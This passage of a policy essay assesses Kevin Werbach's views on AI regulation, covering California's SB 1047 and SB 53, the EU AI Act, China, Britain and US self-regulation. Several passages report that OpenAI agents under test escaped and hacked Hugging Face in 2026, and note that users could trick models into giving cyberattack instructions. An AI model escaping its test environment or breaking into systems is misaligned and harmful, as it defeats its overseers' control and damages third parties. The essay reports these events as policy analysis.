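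That is correct for the shutdown rule but too generous to the rest of the bill. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not cause critical harm. These included unmodified copies and copies with their safeguards removed, even if the developer did not control them. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it publishes them, so before release it would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. A supporter of the bill may consider this sensible, but it is a real burden on open models.

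Finally, opponents warned that China would overtake the United States. Werbach replied that China already had three AI governance laws and required developers to test large language models extensively before deployment. He thought Chinese regulators were more likely to copy SB 1047 than to exploit it. These rules show that Chinese developers were regulated. But by his own account, Chinese leaders feared that generative AI would overwhelm their control of content and public opinion, and that safety failures would undermine "social stability". Rules written partly to control content may burden developers more or less than an American safety law would, so their existence does not show which country would gain an advantage.

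### Precaution under uncertainty

In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Dean Ball still opposed the bill after the same amendments. He thought the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because the new board would approve safety guidance that developers would have to treat as rules. He also expected courts to turn the care standard into something close to strict liability, in which a developer is liable for harm however careful it was. A critical harm could result from a model giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and users could trick nearly any model of the time into doing that. The bill would also have required developers to file a yearly statement on how their precautions might fall short, which Ball predicted officials would use against open models.

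His broader argument was about the burden of proof. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone committed with a computer, and he was sure it would have made computing worse. He granted that if AI became dangerous enough, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest responses. He did not think that had happened, and he wanted policy to respond to known facts instead of guesses about a technology whose course was radically uncertain.

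Werbach shared much of Ball's doubt about the danger, writing that fears of catastrophic AI failures "might well be overblown — my intuition is they will be." But he drew the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty. Because the possible harm was so large, he considered reasonable preventive action pragmatic even if the harm would probably never come.

Werbach and Ball disagreed mainly about whether the bill's protection justified its burdens. Werbach thought it would add little burden because the major labs had already promised to do most of what it required. Ball also counted the precedent as a burden, since a first mandate makes later ones easier. Ball's position is fairly close to the one Werbach took on the internet in 1997.

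### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the public might feel falsely secure. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

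The point about smaller models is fair, as Birch shows. The complaint about high-risk settings faults a safety bill for not being a governance law. Werbach had already said that California would also need rules for deployed systems and that SB 1047 did not replace them. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the claim that the bill restricted basic functions. He did not believe that Newsom had really vetoed it for covering too little.

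### SB 53 and Werbach's warning

Before the veto, Werbach wrote of the bill, "If it fails, it's hard to see another measure gaining sufficient support." This worried him more than the warnings about innovation did. Kohler and Klaus (2024) were more hopeful soon after the veto. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, they thought that supporters of safety regulation could learn from the fight and tailor their next attempts.

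Newsom sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations mostly resembled the policies he had just vetoed, but the group said little about legal liability. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

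SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments in a public report. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents who report a serious danger.

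SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and its shutdown and audit requirements. An earlier draft, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have introduced yearly audits in 2030. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Aspen would have risked $16 million for a first violation under SB 1047 but would risk at most $1 million under SB 53. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In Wharton's *SB 53*, Jon Iwry, a fellow of Werbach's Lab, sees the concessions as necessary to give the bill a better chance of survival.

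Taken literally, Werbach's prediction was therefore wrong within about a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on frontier AI. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent safety assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. But Werbach was partly right to question whether governments could impose "significant" safety mandates on the major labs. California's law covers disclosure and whether companies keep their own promises, and the state did not revive the parts of SB 1047 that would have let it judge whether a developer had been careful enough.

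The difference mattered in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law probably did not apply because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 1047 might well have covered the attack, because it would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred.

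In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three months later the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the allegation is true, it gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the danger came from the test environment as well as the models. It would also support Werbach's decision to aim regulation at developers, because OpenAI was responsible for both.

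## The EU AI Act, US policy and the limits of self-regulation

A month before he endorsed SB 1047, Werbach surveyed AI regulation in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain in *AI Policy 2.0* (2024). He chose them for their economic power and importance in developing AI. He expected all four to change their approach soon and made several forecasts that can now be checked against what happened.

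### Whether law can keep up

The essay starts from what scholars call the "pacing problem", the argument that technology changes ever faster while legislatures get slower and more divided. Old laws then fit new products badly or leave companies unsure of the rules, and innovation suffers. Werbach's main reply is that judges and regulators can interpret old laws to apply them to new facts. American courts can work out how the eighteenth-century First Amendment applies to social media, even though he thinks the current Supreme Court is deeply misguided. He accepts that some problems need new legislation, but says the law does not have to change as fast as the technology.

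Werbach had a good example in an Illinois statute from 2008, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans without consent and lets people sue for fixed sums. Knowledge at Wharton reports that on a panel in late 2024 he called it the most significant AI law ever passed, judged by its influence on companies. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, later raised to $650 million, to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature, and it shut the feature down. The Illinois legislators did not have to foresee modern machine learning, because they regulated the collection of biometric data rather than a particular technique. The example shows that a well-drafted statute can last, but it doesn't quite show that old law is enough, because Illinois had to pass a new one.

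By November 2025 Werbach sounded more sympathetic to the pacing argument. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, he writes that traditional regulation may not work for AI because the technology changes too fast and involves too many uncertainties for rigid rules (Werbach, 2025). The two statements are compatible if he means that a broad standard, such as a ban on discrimination, survives technical change better than a detailed rule. That would also explain why he could support SB 1047, with its flexible standard of care, and still have doubts about the EU AI Act.

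### The AI Act

Werbach thought there had always been flaws in the standard account of early 2024, in which Europe led the world in regulating AI, China regulated it for political control, and the United States and Britain lagged behind or left companies alone. Europe had passed the most comprehensive law, but nobody yet knew what complying with it would involve.

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, including social scoring and most emotion detection in schools and workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but developers must manage the risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Organizations that use these systems have fewer duties. Developers of chatbots mostly have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and most other software has no new obligations. Separate rules cover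 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with additional duties for the most powerful.

On the 2024 panel, Werbach described the EU AI Act as "comprehensive, top-down, detailed, and prescriptive", but said that no country was seriously trying to regulate all AI. In *SB 1047*, he was more worried about the Act's detailed list of requirements for high-risk systems than about California's bill.

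Yet those requirements look a lot like his own advice to companies, which also calls for testing, records and people with the authority to step in. He presumably objects to making one long list compulsory for very different organisations. In the essay he names no duty he would drop, so it is hard to tell how much of the high-risk tier he would keep. He has made these criticisms in newsletters and interviews, which leave little room for such detail. The latest research on his Wharton profile is a 2024 paper on blockchain governance rather than AI law.

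Werbach thought the Act's rules on foundation models left important questions unanswered because lawmakers had rushed to add them late in the drafting, after generative AI had taken off. Alex Engler, who directs a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania, also called the addition hasty at the Accountable AI Lab's conference in February 2026, according to Wharton. Werbach also noted that the European Union still had to staff its new AI Office and develop standards and codes of practice. National regulators would make some of the key decisions, and they might disagree, even though the Act is supposed to apply uniformly.

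Werbach also thought companies had begun "calling Europe's bluff". European lawmakers had assumed that their market was too large for any company to ignore, but in the summer of 2024 Apple and Meta held back some of their most advanced AI features. He considered this a legitimate choice, similar to the one American platforms had made about China, and noted that the two companies were able to make it because they had few major rivals, none of them European.

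The episode is weaker evidence about the AI Act than he suggests. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's announcement followed a dispute over the use of personal data for training. Both companies brought AI features to the European Union the following spring. The episode is also hard to reconcile with his argument a month later that a safety law would not drive the big labs out of California. The difference may be that a company can delay a product in one market with fairly little harm to its business, whereas it would have to leave the business if it stopped developing frontier models.

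### The forecast of an "AI Act 2.0"

Werbach predicted that Europe would have to revise the Act. He thought the foundation-model rules were inadequate and that Europeans, given their "pro-regulatory bent", would not leave them that way. He added that the revision would happen in a different political environment, because the European Parliament had moved decidedly to the right.

The revision came two years later in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude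 images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had started to apply.

Werbach was right that Europe would reopen the Act, and right about the changed politics, but he had expected the pressure to come from people who wanted better rules for foundation models. The Omnibus mainly gave companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements, which he had criticised for their detail. Only the new ban clearly fits his view that Europe was inclined to regulate more. He deserves some credit for noting in the same essay that the technical standards were unfinished, since the Commission justified the delay partly by their late arrival.

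In early 2025, Werbach told The Philadelphia Citizen that the European Union would not step back from implementing the AI Act just because the United States took a different view. The EU has since pushed back its timetable, but the Act remains law and its original bans already apply.

### China and Britain

China's AI laws cover recommendation systems, deepfakes and generative AI. Before release, a public chatbot must pass a test that checks, among other things, whether its answers respect "core socialist values". Werbach mentioned a man arrested for using ChatGPT to invent news of a train crash, but he thought political control was only part of the explanation for China's approach. China's leaders also regard AI as a strategic technology, and they had already softened the draft rules on generative AI to avoid holding back Chinese companies. He noted that they were moving slowly on a comprehensive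 AI law, and in November 2026 China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation.

Werbach has given different reasons for China's AI rules. In July 2024 he stressed control of content. A few months later, in an article on American policy, he wrote that China regulates AI more extensively than the United States because spectacular failures could damage the whole industry's reputation. Both motives may be real, but the second makes China a much more attractive example for an American audience, and he offers no evidence for it in the article.

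His 2025 article finds an uncomfortable similarity between the United States and China. China has long used algorithms to govern. Under President Trump, American officials pushed to combine federal data and use AI across government agencies, and immigration officers made more use of facial recognition. The European Union, by contrast, bans social scoring and limits police use of facial recognition. Werbach suggests that the United States and China might even cooperate in resisting such limits, though he does not recommend it. He seems keener on joint work to prevent catastrophic accidents, modeled on the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. He concedes that neither government is likely to give up uses of AI with military value, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks.

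Werbach attributed the British Conservative government's "pro-innovation" approach to Brexit, since ministers deliberately contrasted it with the EU's rules. Labour had just taken office with a vague promise of binding rules for the biggest developers, and he thought Britain would probably pass significant AI legislation before the United States. By December 2026 neither country had a comprehensive AI law. That month, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

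### The United States without a federal AI law

In *Even Under Trump, AI Governance Is Here to Stay*, written after the 2024 election, Werbach (2025) argues that most regulation covering AI never mentions it. Discrimination law applies to hiring software, for instance, and writers and artists can sue AI companies under copyright law for copying their work. He calls the federal government "only a minor actor" even in rules written specifically for AI, because the states had passed dozens of laws and a large state's rules can change what companies do nationwide. At the Lab's 2026 conference, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that state legislators had introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and well over 1,200 in 2025.

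Werbach expected Trump's victory to change less than many people feared or hoped. Eight days after the vote, he published *The New Trumpian Politics of AI, Part I*, subtitled "The Election Changed Everything and Nothing". President Biden had relied mainly on "soft law", meaning guidance and incentives for companies to govern themselves, because Congress so rarely passes legislation. Werbach thought much of this would survive, including the risk management work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even if Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI.

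Trump did repeal it in January 2025. By that November, Werbach reported that the administration had rolled back federal work on AI governance and narrowed NIST's efforts to cybersecurity and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He still thought the two presidents had more in common than their rhetoric suggested. But in his own terms, the continuity he had forecast held fairly well for AI safety and poorly for AI governance, since bias and privacy became lower priorities.

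His forecast about preemption was more accurate. In July 2024 he wrote that under a Republican government, whether to override state AI laws would become a major debate in Congress. He later explained to The Philadelphia Citizen that a government opposed to regulation cannot do nothing, because the states will then write the rules, and the more they write, the greater the pressure to override them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

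Proposals for federal preemption of state AI laws usually exempt "generally applicable" laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains why that phrase is hard to apply. California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it places new duties specifically on AI companies. A Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices is a less clear case, because it covers copying by any technology but legislators passed it with AI in mind. Werbach distinguishes AI-specific rules from general ones to show that AI is already regulated. If Congress adopts preemption, courts may have to make the same distinction to decide which state laws remain in force.

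By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

### Self-regulation with a backstop

Werbach predicted that "industry self-regulation" would be the catchphrase of American AI policy for the next four years. He was fairly hopeful about it because developers had already invested in safety staff and users would not adopt products that kept failing dangerously. He expected banks, hospitals and energy companies to lobby against new requirements, but he thought they were used to regulation and understood the value of governance.

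Werbach did not think self-regulation could work by itself. Some companies would ignore voluntary standards, and if that gave them an advantage, their competitors would have to follow. He called this a race to the bottom. He therefore wanted government rules and sanctions "at least as a backstop".

His model of effective self-regulation was FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the industry, and it writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. But federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. An AI version would need a similar law and protection against capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Werbach called capture "a big concern" on the 2024 panel. In August 2026, *How to Design a Better AI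 Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discussed a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that the White House was reportedly reviewing.

The administration had by then become less hostile to oversight. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* links the change partly to the departure in March 2026 of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Werbach had warned of "erratic policy moves", but his forecast of self-regulation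 did not anticipate so much federal control over releases.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, is closer to what Werbach predicted. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The accord shows the same weakness under Werbach's definition of accountability. The companies have accepted obligations, and auditors may be able to evaluate them, but the accord attaches no legal penalty to failure and so lacks the kind of backstop he asked for.

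### Lessons from bank supervision

Werbach has looked to banking for another model with Peter Conti-Brown, a Wharton colleague who studies financial regulation. Their series appeared in Conti-Brown's newsletter, with guest posts by other scholars and writers. Its three main instalments, which Werbach shared with his own readers on 5 March 2025, are an introduction, a history of AI risk management and a survey of AI law as of November 2024.

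Bank supervisors examine a bank's internal records, question its managers and press them to correct weaknesses, often before the bank has broken any rule. In ordinary regulation, by contrast, an agency writes rules and punishes those who break them. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as risk management that the government and the bank share unequally, with the bank keeping front-line control.

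One attraction of supervision for AI is flexibility, because an examiner can adjust to each company in a way that a uniform rule cannot. In *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the series (Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese, 2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese identifies the extreme variety of AI tools, uses and harms as the fundamental difficulty in regulating them. Supervision would also let outsiders see problems early, which the Federal Trade Commission could not do at Rite Aid.

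The series promises "anti-lessons" from banking as well as lessons. On Conti-Brown and Vanatta's account, the relationship between governments and the financial system that supports supervision would be the hardest thing to copy. Governments have in effect guaranteed the system's resilience, and supervision developed to manage that commitment. AI developers have no such guarantee, so a supervisor would need another source of authority over them. It would also have to avoid implying that the government would rescue a supervised lab, a danger Werbach raised in his account of The DAO. Examiners who work closely with a few powerful companies may also be especially prone to regulatory capture.

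The idea has gained support at Wharton. Conti-Brown discussed it in a Knowledge at Wharton podcast episode released in August 2026. A month later, Harker (2026) argued for it in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, published in the trade newspaper *American Banker*. Harker is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and now teaches at Wharton.

### The 2026 interviews

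Werbach gave two interviews on the subject to Knowledge at Wharton after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the publication's summaries, *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (August 2026) covers why AI governance is so difficult and "why companies can't be left to regulate themselves", and in *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (October 2026) he explains why government regulation "may be necessary to keep frontier AI in check".

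The summaries are poor evidence that Werbach has taken a harder line since 2024, because the wording is Wharton's, not his. "May be necessary" is also, if anything, milder than his support for SB 1047. In 2024 he gave the labs a good deal of credit, writing that all the major ones, with the arguable exception of Elon Musk's xAI, had made voluntary safety commitments. He added that they were working on techniques such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But he wrote this while defending the bill, which would have made such work a legal duty, and a few months later he wrote that private initiatives can fail.

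The July attack weakens Werbach's 2024 argument that a safety law would cost the labs little. OpenAI, one of the labs he had in mind, lost control of agents during its own testing. If voluntary safety work leaves gaps that large, a law that closed them would probably cost the labs more than he suggested, but the reason to pass it would also be stronger.
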